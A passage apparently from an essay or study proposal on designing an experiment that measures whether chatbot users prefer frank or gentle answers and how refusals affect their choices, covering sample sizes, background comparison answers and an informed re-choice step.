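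The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that, with no payment involved, people choose the frank version 55% of the time when two versions differ in frankness. Researchers would need about 780 such choices to have an 80% chance of detecting this preference. With eight versions, four sevenths of random pairs differ in frankness, so researchers would need roughly 1,400 participants, and more once payments vary. If the true figure were 51.5%, they would need about 15,000 participants.

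Some participants would never get an answer that depended on the setting being tested. A person who uses the chatbot for spreadsheets may not see a refusal in a month, so their choice would provide no evidence about refusals. To identify these participants, the software could generate a second answer in the background under the other setting and record how often the two differed in substance. Researchers could then estimate the weights among people for whom the setting made a difference.

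After the real choice, the researchers would explain neutrally how the two versions differed and let participants choose again, with the second choice deciding which version they got. They could also ask which version should be the default for everyone. If participants first chose the gentle version without knowing how the two differed, then switched after learning that it held back criticism, they had probably mistaken the lack of criticism for approval. Those who keep the gentle version and would also make it the default for everyone have endorsed holding back criticism about as clearly as anyone can through a choice.
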